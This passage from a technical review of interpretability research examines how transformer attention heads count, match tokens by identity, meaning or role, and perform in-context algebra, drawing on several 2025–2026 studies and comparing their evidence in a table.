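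The evidence for the change in distance comes from attention maps alone. Tao and Barkeshli took the eight most attended positions for each token and averaged over all positions and heads in a layer, so the result does not show what any single head does. Accuracy rose in steps at positions that are powers of two, which fits their explanation. They also ablated individual heads and found that some in the last layers mattered for one type of generator but very little for another. That experiment did not test whether the heads needed to attend at particular distances.

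### Heads that share one job

Counting requires neither role. In *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer attention-only network to decide whether a string had more 1s than 0s, with 2s mixed in as noise. The network had no position vectors, so it could not contain a manipulation head. At the equals sign that ended the string, the useful heads attended about equally to 0s and 1s and at least ten times less to 2s. These heads selected tokens by content, but not by matching them to the current token.

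If a head ignores the 2s completely and gives equal weight to the other digits, its output (apart from a constant contribution from other tokens) depends only on the share of 1s:

```
output = v_0 + (v_1 − v_0) · n_1 / (n_0 + n_1)
```

Here n_0 and n_1 are the numbers of 0s and 1s, and v_0 and v_1 are the vectors the head copies from them. The network only has to check whether the share exceeds one half. This is much easier than counting minus signs in LEGO, where each extra sign reverses the answer.

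When the researchers fitted a new linear classifier to each head's output, about half of the 16 heads gave more than 98% accuracy and about 40% were close to chance. But when they kept the network's own output layer and zero-ablated all heads except one, accuracy was 50% for 15 of the 16 heads. The output layer gave many heads a strong bias towards one answer, and these biases had to balance each other out. Ablation alone would have made it look as if the heads did different parts of the count, when many had solved the same problem.

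Zsámboki and colleagues also changed the attention weights directly. When they removed all attention to 2s and kept the ratio of the weights on 0s and 1s between 0.1 and 10, every head's output separated the two answers almost perfectly. The heads that had failed therefore needed only a different attention pattern, with no change to their output-value weights.

The studies differ in what they match and in how directly they tested it:

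| Study | Matching of identical symbols | Attention by position | Evidence beyond attention maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exoo and colleagues | Yes, through copied labels | From a number to the variable before it | Weights and probes |
| Qiu and colleagues | Not reported | To digits at fixed or changing distances | Ablation of three heads |
| Tao and Barkeshli | Not tested | Long distances first, shorter ones later | None that tests the distances |
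| Zsámboki and colleagues | None, selects 0s and 1s | None, no position vectors | Changed attention weights |

### When symbols have no fixed meaning

In LEGO, a variable's value changes from sentence to sentence, but `+`, `-` and `1` always mean the same thing. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) removes these fixed meanings too. Its tokens stand for elements of a group, and the assignment changes with each sequence, so the network has to infer the meanings from facts stated in the sequence, such as `ab=c`. The network reached near-perfect accuracy and generalised to groups absent from training.

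Todd and colleagues designed special test data to separate possible methods, and found three that the networks learned consistently:

- A dedicated head copies answers from facts with the factors in the opposite order. In a commutative group, `ab=c` also gives the answer to `ba`.
- The network recognises facts that contain the identity element, which leaves every other element unchanged.
- The network keeps track of which tokens belong to the group and rules out answers by cancellation. If `ab=c`, for example, then `a` times any other element cannot be `c`.

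The copying head is most like association, but it needs a fact that matches two symbols in reverse order rather than a single symbol. Cancellation resembles neither role because it uses earlier facts to rule out answers, not to retrieve one.

### Matching by meaning or by role

Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in large models also match tokens with similar meanings. If A* resembles A and B* resembles B, a text with A* B* followed by A could lead the model to predict B. This would let a head help with translation by finding the corresponding word in the other language and predicting the equivalent of what came next. They give examples of heads that behave this way but say they cannot yet prove the mechanism in general.

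A head that matches identical tokens can also do some matching by meaning without any change to its weights, because similar words often have similar embeddings. Suppose an exact match has an attention score 6.3 above the other tokens, which gives it a weight of 0.90 among 62 tokens. If the input has no exact match but contains a token whose embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the current token's, that token scores 4.4 above the others and gets a weight of 0.57. Matching by identity and matching by meaning can therefore differ only in degree.

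Some patterns depend on how tokens relate to each other rather than on what they mean. After `k m k` and `p s p`, the natural continuation of `t r` is `t`. An induction head that matches on `r` can't predict this, because there is no earlier `r` in the sequence. The model has to detect that the third item repeats the first in each example, although the letters differ.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied such rules in Llama3-70B, an open language model from Meta. They describe three stages:

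1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads convert tokens to abstract variables according to their relations. In the example, `k m k` and `p s p` both become A B A.
2. In intermediate layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of variables, so A B leads to A.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token that A stands for in the current example, here `t`.

The symbolic induction heads do for variables what ordinary induction heads do for tokens, so a template for identical tokens would miss them.

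*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports three first-layer heads that behave as expected for the first stage, in a model that the researchers trained themselves. Patching the heads' outputs between inputs with different rules had the predicted effect on the model, and their attention patterns also fitted the role. The researchers then compared the heads' outputs across inputs to check that they encoded a token's role in the pattern instead of its identity.

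An association head could produce such a representation if it copied positions, as the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 seem to do. The last letter of `k m k` would attend to the first `k` and receive the position vector for the first item. The last letter of `p s p` would receive the same vector, although the two examples share no letters.
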